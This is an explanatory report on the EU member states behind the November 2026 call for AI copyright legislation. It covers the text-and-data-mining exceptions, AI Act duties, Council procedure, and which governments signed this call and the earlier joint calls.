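# The EU member states behind the November 2026 call for AI copyright legislation

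## Background: EU copyright law on AI and who can change it

In November 2026, Germany and ten other EU member states urged the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose new legislation to protect copyright in the age of AI, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). By the time culture ministers met in Brussels on 20 November, fifteen states supported the call, as Hesse reported in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026). These states want AI companies to pay authors and other rightsholders for using their works. Existing EU law gives authors at best an indirect way to get that money, and culture ministers do not usually negotiate copyright law.

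### The mining exceptions and the opt-out

Under EU law, an author has the exclusive right to authorise copies of a work, so anyone else who copies it needs the author's permission or a statutory exception. This rule affects the training of generative models because developers usually have to copy content into a dataset, format it and process it during training and testing (Verfassungsblog, 2025). American developers can invoke "fair use", an open-ended defence, but EU law provides only specific exceptions. Those relevant to AI training date from 2019.

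Directive (EU) 2019/790 (the 2019 copyright directive), the EU's last major copyright reform, introduced two exceptions for text and data mining. The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rightsholders cannot opt out of Article 3 or enforce a contract term that forbids such mining.

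Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial companies. It lets them copy lawfully accessible works for any kind of mining and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The exception applies only where rightsholders have not expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", which for material on the open web means something like a machine-readable signal. The European Commission restated this condition in its formal reply to Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

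That reservation, known as the opt-out, is often a few lines in robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) what not to access. Anyone may mine a work free of charge unless it carries a reservation. If it does, Article 4 no longer covers the work, the exclusive right applies again and a developer needs a licence. Neither article sets a price or creates a claim to payment, so any money an author gets has to come from the power to refuse permission.

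In practice the power is weak. Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?*, a post on the legal publisher's copyright blog, attributes this partly to technology, since no standard for expressing a reservation is widely used. The larger problem is that most developers who train on European content operate outside the EU, and the EU's attempts to reach them have so far changed little in their behaviour. On the technical side, the European Commission is trying to get the parties to agree on machine-readable formats, and it has a study under way on a registry that would recognise opted-out works by a digital fingerprint. Unlike a robots.txt file, which covers only a website, a fingerprint could identify copies of a work elsewhere.

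A more basic dispute is whether Article 4 covers the training of generative AI at all. One argument that it does is that training extracts statistical patterns from text, which is close to how the directive defines text and data mining. The EU's legislators seem to have read it that way when they passed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. According to Recital 105 of the Act, providers of general-purpose AI models need authorisation to mine works whose owners have opted out, which would be an odd thing to say if training fell outside the mining exception.

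Opponents answer that the legislators of 2019 had analysis in mind, whereas a generative model uses the works it has analysed to produce output that competes with their authors. They cite the "three-step test", which limits every copyright exception in EU law and in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. An exception may apply only in special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and may not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder. The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) recalls this test and describes generative AI as competing directly with creators. If a model trained on novels floods the market with cheap novels, an exception that allows the training arguably fails the second and third steps.

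The pending case *Like Company v Google Ireland*, the first on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the EU, looked likely to settle the matter. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, sued over Google's Gemini chatbot, and a Budapest court asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether the mining exception permits training. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinions advise the Court but do not bind it, recommended that the judges declare the training questions inadmissible. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court's press release, gives as reasons that there is no evidence Like Company's articles were used to train Gemini, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the press publishers' right covers.

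He addressed the substance anyway. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he treats training as involving reproduction and appears to accept that Article 4 allows it, since he finds that the three-step test "does not call for a different interpretation" of the exception. If the Court follows him on admissibility, the question stays formally open, perhaps for years. If it also adopts his apparent view of the substance, authors keep only the opt-out. Neither result would bring them payment for training.

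### One novel, from crawl to claim

Suppose a novelist puts the full text of a book on her own website, open to all, and a developer's crawler downloads it. If her site carries no reservation of rights, and if Article 4 does cover training, the developer has done nothing unlawful and owes her nothing.

If she has reserved her rights, however, the developer should leave the book out or ask her for a licence. It might instead ignore her reservation, or pick up the same text from a pirate site, where her robots.txt file has no effect. Article 4 should not protect the developer in the pirate site case either, because the European Parliament reads "lawful access" as excluding pirated copies.

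Next the developer cleans the text and trains the model on it along with an enormous number of other documents, which produces a set of numerical weights. Most works used in training can't be recovered from the model afterwards, as Wolters Kluwer points out, though courts are hearing cases about the exceptions. No one has a workable method for calculating what a single book contributed to a large model, so it is very hard to set a fair price for it. If the novelist adds her opt-out at this stage, it is too late for this model and helps only with the next one.

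A novelist who sues would have to prove that her book was in the training data, and claimants mostly manage that only when the work is recognisable in the model's output, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*. If the model was trained on her novel but does not reproduce it recognisably, she has very little evidence. She would also have to establish which country's law applies, because copyright is territorial and the training may have taken place in the United States.

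Her position may be somewhat better if a chatbot later fetches her page live to answer a user's question, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The system then uses an identifiable document at an identifiable moment, so the use is easier to trace and price. Most licensing deals known so far concern uses of this kind. Szpunar thinks retrieval can in some circumstances infringe the special right of press publishers, but a novelist does not have that right and would have to rely on ordinary copyright.

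### What the AI Act adds

Article 53 of the AI Act places two copyright duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by identifying and respecting opt-outs. They must also publish a summary of the content they trained on, following a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. According to the Commission's reply to Parliament, the summary should include a description of public and private datasets, a list of all large public ones, the names of the crawlers and the period in which they collected material, and the top 10% of the internet domains that the company scraped. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

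Such a list will probably include a big newspaper's site but almost certainly not our novelist's personal site. The summary also names only domains and datasets, not individual books. The Commission recommends that companies tell rightsholders on request what they took from a particular domain, but companies don't have to answer. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has had the power to enforce both duties since August 2026.

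None of this gives authors a right to payment, even when a company ignores an opt-out or publishes a summary with too little detail. The company answers to the AI Office for those failures. The Act does not settle whether Article 4 covers training.

### Who proposes and who decides

A general right to remuneration would therefore need new legislation, very probably at EU level, because EU law requires every member state to keep the mining exceptions.

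With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The proposal then goes to the Council, where national ministers meet, and to the directly elected European Parliament. Both can amend it, and they must agree on the same text before it becomes law. The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which depends on both the number of states in favour and their share of the EU population.

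The treaties allow the Council, by simple majority, to ask the Commission for a proposal, and Parliament has a similar right. The Commission can refuse but must give its reasons. The fifteen governments behind the November text represent more than half of the EU's twenty-seven states, so they would have enough votes for a formal request if they all supported one. Their joint text is not itself a Council request, because the Council has not voted on it.

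A second gap between the text and a law is that culture ministers do not usually run the negotiations on copyright legislation. The Council is legally one body but meets in different groupings by subject, and its calendar lists the meeting of 20 November as the *Education, Youth, Culture and Sport Council (Culture and Sport)* (2026). Copyright legislation usually goes to the Competitiveness Council, where ministers responsible for the internal market and industry sit, because its main legal basis in the treaties is the internal market. Before it gets there, national officials negotiate the wording in the Council's intellectual property working party, and the member states' ambassadors in Brussels deal with any remaining issues. Culture ministers can lobby their colleagues in the Competitiveness Council.

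In Germany, for example, Wolfram Weimer, the commissioner for culture and media, promoted the November call, but the justice ministry is responsible for copyright. Cornelißen reports that the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, sketched a German model for remuneration at a copyright conference on 9 November. In France and Spain, the culture ministry is in charge of copyright, so a signature from their culture ministers is probably better evidence of the national position than one from a country where another ministry is responsible. Even in France and Spain, the ministries for the economy and digital affairs can expect a say before a binding vote.

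A government can ask for an item under "any other business" when it wants ministers to discuss something that is not otherwise on the agenda. Typically it circulates a short paper, its minister presents it, other ministers say whether they agree, and the Commissioner present may reply. This puts a demand on record and shows the Commission how many governments share it, but it cannot produce a decision. Ministers do not vote on such an item, adopt a common position or give anyone a mandate to negotiate. As Hesse notes, the November call creates no new duties for AI companies, because the Commission would first have to propose a law, which would then have to go through the full legislative procedure.

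### Where the Commission stood in November 2026

The European Parliament pressed for change before the fifteen governments did, adopting a resolution on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. According to Parliament's official summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, its members considered current copyright law insufficient for licensing works to generative AI and wanted an additional legal framework.

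The committee text that went to the plenary, written by the German conservative Axel Voss, was more specific. It proposed an itemised list of every protected work used in training. If a company failed to meet its transparency duties, courts would presume that it had used the work unless the company proved otherwise. The novelist would then not have to prove that her book was used, which is the hardest part of her lawsuit. The text also called for EU copyright law to apply to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained, and asked the Commission to examine payment for past uses. It rejected a global licence in return for a flat fee.

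The vote is weaker than it looks from the count of 460. Parliament passed an own-initiative resolution, which does not bind the Commission, and did not use its treaty right to request a proposal. The committee text also asked for an urgent assessment of existing law "without presupposing the need for legislative revision", so members who wanted clarity but had no great wish for a new directive could support it.

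On 12 May, in a debate among culture ministers that eight member states had initiated, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said she was "willing to consider new measures" for creators, according to Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration*. The next day, the Commission opened a call for evidence, which ran until 25 June. The debate probably did not cause the call, since the Commission can hardly have written the document overnight.

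The call covered two separate exercises, a review of how the 2019 copyright directive has worked and a possible targeted legislative initiative, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026). Wolters Kluwer takes the separation as a sign that the Commission did not, at that stage, expect to reopen the directive's text. In that case, Articles 3 and 4 could stay unchanged, with new rules on AI added alongside them.

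The Commission's own description of the possible rules, reproduced in Europalov's *Opphavsrettsmiljø for europeisk kreativitet og innovasjon* (2026), emphasizes making licensing between rightsholders and AI providers easier. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules*, adds better conditions for paying creators and easier access to protected content for AI companies. The options include more information about the works that companies use, mediation or arbitration of licensing disputes, and measures against AI imitations of performers. Wolters Kluwer's *Europe’s next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality*, a second post on the same blog, notes that the Commission also left open the possibility of acting without legislation.

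*A Blind Spot* objects to these options because the call for evidence treats "use of works by AI" as one thing, although training and live retrieval raise different legal questions and have different markets. Arbitration suits retrieval, where someone can put a value on a particular use. For training, it would either be unworkable at scale or turn into a blanket licence, because nobody can say what one work was worth to the model. Payment for training would need something closer to a levy or a collective scheme. That seems right, and it means that a law that only "facilitates licensing" could give most authors nothing for the training that prompted the complaint.

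In its later reply to Parliament, the European Commission promised only to "explore the need" for adjustments to copyright law or for additional measures. On 29 September it again sought views from interested parties, through a targeted consultation open until 3 November. The Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis* lists four topics: the use of protected content in AI, online piracy of content such as live events, the right of performers and music producers to equitable remuneration, and copyright in scientific research. AI takes up the largest share of the Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, with three of the six thematic parts, including one on licensing and enforcement and another on imitations of performers.

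A possible proposal is expected during 2027, with no more specific date available. OPI's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform* (2026) relays this timetable from the Commission, along with a provisional title, "Directive enhancing the copyright environment for European creativity and innovation". OPI is the Greek copyright organisation. The Commission has also promised a strategy on AI and creative content for the first quarter of 2027, but this will be a policy paper and will not change anyone's rights. Even a prompt proposal would take a long time to become national law. The 2019 copyright directive took more than two and a half years from proposal to adoption, and member states then had another two years to write it into national law.

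Weimer's office presented the November call as an initiative for a better copyright environment for creativity and innovation in Europe, as Schlinger reports in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* (2026). This description nearly matches the title of the Commission's own project. The governments made their call two weeks after the Commission's consultation closed. The Commission was already preparing what they asked for, but had not yet committed to a law or to any form of payment.

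## The November note and its signatories

News reports name six of the fifteen governments behind the November note: Germany, France, Spain, Poland, Austria and the Netherlands. The other nine names and most of the signing order are unconfirmed. The six include four of the EU's five most populous states, which matters because population counts in a Council vote.

| State | Named by | When it signed |
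|---|---|---|
| Germany | Euronews, Hesse, Schlinger | Led the note; one of the eleven |
| France | Hesse, Schlinger | Probably late, on 19 or 20 November |
| Spain | Hesse, Schlinger | By 20 November |
| Poland | Hesse | By 20 November |
| Austria | Schlinger | By 20 November |
| Netherlands | Schlinger | By 20 November |
| Nine others | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The number of signatories grew during the week of the meeting. On Tuesday 17 November, Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) put it at eleven, as did the Albanian news site 24 ore's *Gjermania dhe 10 vende të BE-së kërkojnë rregulla të reja* (2026). Two days later, Burnod (2026), in *IA et droit d’auteur*, expected twelve states to make the request. By Friday there were fifteen, according to both Hesse and *15 EU-Staaten wollen Urheberrecht an KI-Zeitalter anpassen* (2026). If those counts are right, one government joined by Thursday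 and three more by Friday.

France was probably one of those three. Burnod reports that on the Thursday, French rightsholders' representatives were pressing President Emmanuel Macron, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu and Culture Minister Catherine Pégard to support a European initiative. They would have had little reason to do so if France had already signed.

If France signed late, it would not be the first time. In May 2025, Hungary, Italy, Portugal and Spain presented a paper on copyright and AI to the culture ministers. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2025) lists France separately, as a state that supported the four orally. A late signature would therefore not necessarily mean that the French culture ministry was reluctant.

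The best clue to the nine unidentified signatories is an earlier paper, the Council of the European Union's *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (2026), which Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovenia, Slovakia and Spain submitted in May 2026. Three of these states are among the six confirmed signatories in November, which makes the other five plausible signatories. They can't be counted as confirmed, because the May paper's title mentions only assessing the legal framework, and a government can want an assessment without wanting a new law.

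### What the governments want

All fifteen governments want the Commission to present a legislative proposal as soon as possible and rightsholders to receive appropriate payment when AI companies use their works. Hesse attributes three further demands to Wolfram Weimer, the German culture commissioner: more transparency about training data, better means of enforcing existing copyright, and continued lawful access to protected content for AI companies. These may well come from the joint text, since Germany led it, but Weimer could also have been adding Germany's own demands.

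The request for a legislative proposal goes further than anything the Commission had promised, because the Commission had left open the option of acting without legislation. A recommendation or a technical standard for opt-outs would not meet the request, but almost any kind of law would. The Commission could propose a separate directive on licensing, changes to the text and data mining exceptions in the 2019 copyright directive, or an extension of the transparency duties in the AI Act. A government that wants only one of these can still sign the note, because the request is only for "a legislative proposal".

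The demand for transparency could likewise mean anything from somewhat longer versions of the summaries that the AI Act already requires to the itemised list of works proposed in the European Parliament's committee text, which would let the novelist see whether a developer had used her book. Better enforcement could range from mediation to the presumption of use proposed in the same text.

Payment and access are harder to reconcile. If the law guarantees AI companies access to protected works, a novelist cannot refuse them and can only claim payment. If she keeps the right to refuse, they get access only when she agrees to a price. "Lawful access" fits either arrangement, since a company can have it through a licence or through an exception that requires payment. This ambiguity helps to get signatures, but it leaves a choice that would probably divide the signatories to the negotiations.

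The demands also do not specify who would pay whom, or for what. Companies might owe money for training a model, for fetching a page live to answer a question, or for what the model produces. The payer might be the developer or a business that builds a product on its model. Authors and their publishers would have to divide the money, and either might collect it individually or through a collecting society, which licenses many rightsholders' works together and distributes the proceeds.

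*EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) reports that the German government has since given its own answer in a position paper sent to the Commission on 27 November. The article should be read with some caution, because it gives legislators "roughly 18 months" to meet a mid-2027 deadline that was about seven months away. But its main point is consistent with Cornelißen's report earlier that month on the German government's plans for payment based on AI output.

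Under the payment model Mills describes, companies would pay when AI-generated text, music or video competes directly with human work. For example, a chatbot might answer a news question so fully that the user never opens the article, and the publisher loses advertising revenue or a subscription. Rightsholders who allow unrestricted training would receive royalties through collecting societies, while those who opt out of the collective arrangement could negotiate their own licences. The rules would apply to every AI model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it, and the German government accepts that this could raise development costs or restrict market access.

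This would be a large change for the novelist, who could leave her site open, without an opt-out, and still be paid. She might not have to prove that her book was in the training data either, if the collecting society divided the money by some other measure. If she opted out, she would again have to negotiate alone with a company that may not need her book.

The difficulty then becomes defining "competes". A model competes with a crime novelist when it writes crime novels but not when it summarises the minutes of a meeting, even though it may have learned to write partly from her books. According to Mills, the German paper does not settle who would decide such cases or how to calculate the fees.

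There is no good evidence that the other fourteen governments accept this model. Mills writes in the article's summary that fourteen states back the rule on models trained abroad, but in the body writes only that Germany belongs to a fourteen-state coalition for faster legislation. The number is probably wrong too, because according to the headline of the German government's press release, which Hesse links to, fourteen states are joining a German initiative, which makes fifteen with Germany.

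### The meeting of 20 November

The culture ministers met on Friday 20 November, the date given in the Council's calendar and later reports, though Euronews put the meeting on a Thursday. Schlinger writes that fifteen culture ministers had placed copyright and generative AI on the agenda, with the message that it was "time to act". This is the clearest indication of which ministries backed the note.

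Weimer argued for the initiative there. In a statement that Schlinger quotes, he said that creative diversity must not be a free raw material for the AI industry, and that anyone who uses creative work must pay appropriately for it. He called for transparency, strong copyright and fair competition.

Copyright was one of several subjects that day. Hesse lists planned age limits for social media, a revision of the EU's audiovisual media rules, and a cultural work plan for 2027 to 2030 that is to take more account of AI's effects on culture and media. Weimer also repeated his call for European ownership of TikTok. The German press release presented copyright and the protection of minors together, as parts of an initiative to protect "the digital space", so its headline alone could leave unclear what the fourteen states had joined. Weimer's office stated that Germany and fourteen others had asked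 the Commission for a proposal on copyright.

The content of the Commission's reply on 20 November is unconfirmed, as is whether any minister outside the fifteen signatories spoke for or against the request. These gaps are serious because a sympathetic remark from a state that had not signed, or an objection from a large state, would be better evidence of the prospects for a future majority than another speech by Weimer.

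Rightsholders welcomed the initiative. Tobias Holzmüller, head of the German music collecting society GEMA, called it a significant step and thanked Weimer for leading it. He said Europe was finally making progress on legislation against the "theft" of protected content by AI, although the Commission had not yet proposed any. GESAC, the umbrella organisation of European authors' collecting societies, called the joint declaration a strong signal and a sign of growing recognition that authors' rights and remuneration require legislation.

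Both organisations have an interest in the outcome, because GEMA and the other collecting societies that GESAC represents would collect and distribute the money if the EU adopted a collective scheme like the one in the German paper. Their praise shows that the note met the wishes of an organised and well-connected lobby, but it gives little indication of whether the Commission will act on the note.

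### The call of 3 December

Two weeks later, on Thursday 3 December, thirteen states led by Germany asked the Commission to change the EU's copyright rules, according to 24 ore's *Trembëdhjetë vende të BE-së kërkojnë që kompanitë e inteligjencës artificiale të paguajnë* (2026). Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), which draws on the news agency AFP, says the aim is to oblige AI companies to pay creators. Jornal de Brasília's *Treze países da UE pedem que empresas de IA remunerem criadores* (2026) specifies payments to artists, writers and musicians.

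Satellifacts adds that "Brussels" had already called for this. This presumably refers to the European Parliament's March resolution. It can hardly refer to the Commission, which had not committed to any form of payment.

The list of the thirteen, the ministries that signed and the forum in which they made the call are all unconfirmed. Nothing confirms that any government withdrew, although the counts fall from fifteen to fourteen to thirteen, and the fourteen is probably a miscount. Withdrawing within two weeks would also be odd, since the November note committed its signatories to nothing and a withdrawal would annoy the people the note was meant to please.

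The difference seems more likely to come from a second text with its own signatories than from a late report on the November note. A late report could explain it if thirteen states had formally signed the note and two more had only spoken in its favour, but 24 ore dates the request itself to 3 December. The wording reported in December is also firmer. In November the governments asked for a proposal to strengthen copyright, and in December they asked for a change in the rules that would make AI companies pay. Two governments that were content with the first request may have hesitated over the second.

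Different ministries may also have signed the December call. If it came from the justice or economy ministers who handle copyright in many member states, their thirteen signatures would be better evidence of a future majority than those of fifteen culture ministers. In at least two of the fifteen states, the culture minister would then have signed but the minister responsible for copyright would not. If culture ministers signed again, the December call adds little beyond firmer wording. Until the list is confirmed, it is safer neither to add the thirteen to the fifteen nor to treat them as a subset.

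### What a signature proves

Ministers do not vote on items under "any other business", so the formal record of such a paper is thin. In May 2025, according to the minutes of the Council of the European Union, the ministers "took note of the information provided" by the four submitting states. The entry does not record the views of the states that stayed silent. The paper was in its second revision by then. Governments often have a paper revised to add a late signatory, and some of the four latecomers in November probably joined this way.

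A signature on the November note is good evidence that a culture minister publicly supports asking for a law, but how much it reveals about the rest of the government depends on the country. In Poland, France and Spain, the culture ministry is responsible for copyright, so the minister who signed would also have a large part in preparing the national position. In Austria and the Netherlands, the justice ministry is responsible, so the signature is weaker evidence of the government's position. Germany's culture commissioner, Weimer, does not run copyright policy either, but the justice minister has put forward her own payment model, so support clearly extends beyond his office.

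Signing carries some political risk. Collecting societies will remember who signed, and a government that later opposed all legislation would have to explain why it had changed its position. Opposing a particular proposal would be much easier. A minister who asked for "appropriate" payment in November 2026 can vote against a levy on AI output, or against an itemised list of training data, and still say truthfully that the government wanted a law.

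## Earlier joint calls and the 2025 questionnaire to governments

In May 2025, fifteen culture ministries backed a Portuguese-led call on copyright and AI. The November 2026 note brought support back to that number. Its supporters asked for much more than in 2025, and at least three of them were new.

In 2025, governments also answered a questionnaire on AI and copyright from the Danish Presidency of the Council (the presidency rotates among member states every six months and chairs most Council meetings). A majority of the governments that replied wanted the EU to do more on the subject, but most of the specific measures Denmark suggested had no clear majority behind them.

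### The Portuguese initiative of May 2025

In spring 2025, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were a few months from taking effect, and a voluntary code of practice on how developers can meet those duties was almost finished. In *Call to safeguard copyright in AI development backed by most EU countries*, Bertuzzi (2025) reports that the fifteen culture ministries complained of shortcomings in the code's copyright protections.

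On 7 May, Italy, Portugal and Spain circulated the first version of their paper, *The value of the Culture and creative sectors* (Council of the European Union, 2025), as an "any other business" item for the culture ministers' meeting the following week. Hungary had joined them by the second revision. Their most concrete demand was that developers' public summaries of training data include unique identifiers, such as a book's ISBN or a recording's ISRC. With ISBNs in the summaries, a novelist could check whether a developer had used her book. The Commission's template, issued two months later, does not require such identifiers.

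The three governments also wanted "prior authorisation by rights holders", including the possibility of using the opt-out. Prior authorisation and an opt-out are different systems, so governments that preferred different ones could all have accepted that sentence.

They wanted ministers to discuss the subject, the code of practice to match the AI Act and the 2019 copyright directive, and member states to coordinate in monitoring how developers applied the code. They did not ask for new legislation. In the first version they called for "total" and "absolute" transparency about training data, but the text that the French Ministry of Culture published has only "transparency" in both places. They may have toned it down to win over Hungary or France, or the translator may have dropped the adjectives.

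The French ministry also names all fifteen supporters. It says France, Hungary, Italy and Portugal raised the issue jointly, and eleven more states expressed "general support" in the debate: Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Spain. The minutes of the Council of the European Union, in an entry that officials corrected a month after the meeting, list Spain as a co-author and France as a state that only spoke, which leaves the total at fifteen. The minutes are probably right, since Spain was already an author of the first version.

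Only four of the fifteen signed a paper, and the rest supported it in a public debate. Ministers risk little by supporting transparency in general terms. Spain had co-written the paper but was already asking for more. Bertuzzi reports that it urged a revision of the 2019 copyright directive. He also expected the culture ministries' positions to clash with those of the economy ministries.

### The eight-state paper of May 2026

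A year later, eight states, among them Germany, Portugal and Spain, submitted a paper for the culture ministers' meeting of 11 and 12 May 2026. Spain seems to have led the effort. Szczepanski (2026) writes in *AI and Copyright* that ministers discussed the subject for nearly an hour at Spain's request, and GESAC (2026) thanks Spain first for getting it onto the agenda.

Most of the paper consists of quotations from the European Parliament's March resolution, including the finding that AI providers had broken copyright rules on a wide scale. This let the eight governments present strong language to their colleagues without fully endorsing it. Their own request is in the last sentence of the Council of the European Union document, which refers to "the need to undertake a thorough assessment of the EU copyright legislative framework". They also wanted ministers to discuss proposals that the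 EU might take forward.

The request was cautious, since the eight were asking for an assessment that was already on its way. They mention that the Commission had told Parliament in April that it was reviewing EU copyright law and would open a public consultation in the summer.

The Spanish culture minister, Ernest Urtasun, went further in the meeting. According to Agence Europe, he wanted to clarify the scope of Article 4 (the general mining exception) and the conditions for training generative models on protected works, and to increase transparency. According to GESAC, Spain wanted the EU to clarify that Article 4 covers only certain acts of reproduction, because a broad reading might conflict with the EU's 2001 copyright directive and the Berne Convention. If the EU adopted the narrower reading, many developers would need licences for works they now treat as free to use. GESAC has an obvious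 interest in describing Spain's position this way, but its account is more detailed, and a government would be unlikely to take up an hour of ministers' time with a request for clarification unless it had an answer in mind. La Moncloa (2026), the Spanish government's website, reports that Urtasun publicly said he wanted Europe "to lead on ambitious regulation that protects cultural creation".

All the ministers who spoke supported the Spanish approach, according to Agence Europe. Portugal asked for transparency and fair remuneration. Latvia said current rules do not deal with generative models, and Croatia called for a "fast and targeted" revision of EU legislation. Neither Latvia nor Croatia had signed the paper, and Croatia's request was stronger than anything in it.

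Commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied that the Commission was examining the 2019 directive's exceptions, including the one for data mining, and its provisions on remuneration and online content-sharing. GESAC says she acknowledged that additional targeted measures "are needed", but Agence Europe quotes her as willing only to consider them.

The draft minutes of the Council of the European Union record only that ministers "took note" of the paper. They list no supporters, but Latvia and Croatia spoke in favour, so the minutes are a poor guide to the debate. The lack of a list does suggest that nobody organised a formal show of support, since the minutes name thirteen states that supported a Slovak paper on children's safety online, presented a day earlier at the same session.

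The same minutes contain a better clue about which states were holding back. Eleven states, including Germany, Spain, France, the Netherlands and Poland, submitted a paper on media regulation for the same morning. France, the Netherlands and Poland were therefore willing to sign a joint paper with Germany and Spain that week, but they did not sign the one on copyright. All three had joined the German call by 20 November. Either nobody had asked them in May or they were not yet ready. The second seems more likely for at least some of them, since the copyright paper was not a secret.

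### Who stayed, who joined and who left

In the table, "co-author" means the state submitted the paper, and "spoke" means its minister backed it in the debate. A dash means no record of support.

| State | May 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Co-author | Co-author | Signed |
| Germany | Spoke | Co-author | Signed, led |
| France | Spoke | – | Signed |
| Austria | – | Co-author | Signed |
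| Poland | – (chaired the Council) | – | Signed |
| Netherlands | – | – | Signed |
| Portugal | Co-author, led | Co-author | Unconfirmed |
| Estonia, Greece, Slovenia | Spoke | Co-author | Unconfirmed |
| Slovakia | – | Co-author | Unconfirmed |
| Croatia, Latvia | Spoke | Spoke | Unconfirmed |
| Hungary, Italy | Co-author | – | Unconfirmed |
| Denmark, Finland, Lithuania | Spoke | – | Unconfirmed |
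| Cyprus | Spoke | – (chaired the Council) | Unconfirmed |
| Ireland | – | – | Unconfirmed (chaired the Council) |
| Belgium, Bulgaria, Czechia, Luxembourg, Malta, Romania, Sweden | – | – | Unconfirmed |

Only Germany and Spain are confirmed supporters of all three calls. Portugal, Estonia, Greece and Slovenia backed both earlier calls, so they are the most likely of the unconfirmed countries to have signed in November. Slovakia, which co-wrote the more recent paper, is almost as likely. If all five signed, four of the fifteen signatories would still be unidentified, and Croatia and Latvia would be the obvious candidates for two of those places.

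Austria and Slovakia joined the calls during 2026, followed by the Netherlands and Poland. Poland's absence in May 2025 means little because it held the Council presidency, and a presidency usually stays neutral on other states' initiatives. The same applies to Cyprus in May 2026 and would apply to Ireland in November.

Hungary and Italy co-wrote the 2025 paper but have no recorded part in the 2026 one, which makes them the most striking absences. Denmark, Finland and Lithuania are also absent from the record after 2025, but they had only expressed general support. Any of these five countries could be among the nine unidentified November signatories, but not all of them if the five most likely candidates also signed, since that would make ten.

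### Did support grow?

The number of supporting governments rose from eight in May 2026 to fifteen in November 2026, the same number as in May 2025. These comparisons mix different kinds of support, since the eight governments in May 2026 had all co-written a paper, while most of the fifteen in 2025 had spoken in support.

The number of governments that signed a joint text rose from four in May 2025 to eight a year later and fifteen in November 2026, assuming that all fifteen were full signatories. If we include governments that only spoke in support, the totals were fifteen, at least ten and at least fifteen. The ten are the eight signatories plus Latvia and Croatia, and there may have been more, because GESAC mentions "broad support" in the debate without listing the speakers. The growth in written support seems the more important trend, because signing requires a prior decision in the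 ministry, often after consulting other ministries, while a minister can support a colleague's paper more or less on the spot.

Austria, the Netherlands and Poland were among the fifteen states in November 2026 but not in May 2025. Both groups had fifteen members, so at least three of the 2025 supporters were absent in November, and at least four if Slovakia signed.

The requests became much stronger. The May 2025 text aimed to "address the issue at the ministerial level" and to ensure transparency under existing law. In May 2026 the eight wanted the EU to assess that law. In November the fifteen asked the Commission to present, as soon as possible, a legislative proposal to strengthen copyright, in the German government's wording as Schlinger quotes it. A government that thought the AI Act was sufficient if developers obeyed it could have supported the first text and perhaps the second,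 but would have had trouble supporting the third.

Part of this escalation follows the Commission's calendar. In May 2025 governments could try to influence a code of practice, and in May 2026 they could encourage a review. By late November 2026 the Commission's consultation had closed, and a legislative proposal was the obvious next request. Some governments had also wanted legislation from the beginning. Spain asked for a revision of the directive in 2025, although its joint paper that year did not include this request. The joint call for legislation is new in November 2026.

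The call of 3 December is harder to place on this scale because the reports differ on how firm it was. According to Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026), the thirteen states asked the Commission to "consider" introducing a statutory right to remuneration for creators whose works are used to develop AI. If that wording is accurate, the thirteen proposed a more specific remedy than the fifteen had in November but pressed the Commission less firmly to adopt it.

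### The Danish questionnaire

Joint calls attract governments that already agree, so the others have to be asked for their views. On 27 June 2025, a few days before its presidency began, Denmark sent every member state a questionnaire on press publishers' rights and the licensing of protected works to AI companies, with some further questions on performers.

Article 15 of the 2019 copyright directive links the two subjects. It gives press publishers a right over the online use of their articles by services such as news aggregators. It was an earlier attempt to make technology companies pay for content they use on a large scale, and Denmark wanted to know how it had worked.

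The Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025), Denmark's summary of the replies, reports mixed results. A small majority of governments knew of licences under Article 15, but eight knew of none. Several reported that online services showed little interest in negotiating, or that some refused to share the data needed to work out a fair price. In one country, the culture ministry rejected a collecting society's proposed tariffs. Several publishers then left the society, which asked the authorities to revoke its authorisation. One government suggested abandoning the right and looking at other ways to support news, such as tax-based subsidies. These replies suggest that a new right against AI companies may not produce money quickly.

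Nineteen states answered the questions on press publishers and the first question on AI, which concerned lawsuits. Twenty answered the rest. Denmark summarised only the first 22 of its 42 questions, because the other twenty were meant to help governments collect the views of companies, rightsholders and other interested parties. It circulated a draft summary on 12 November 2025 for the copyright working party's meeting the next day, and invited comments until 20 November. In *AI and copyright*, Szczepanski (2025) expected a final text in early December. The content of that text is unconfirmed, so the figures here come from the draft, and governments may have corrected some of them afterwards.

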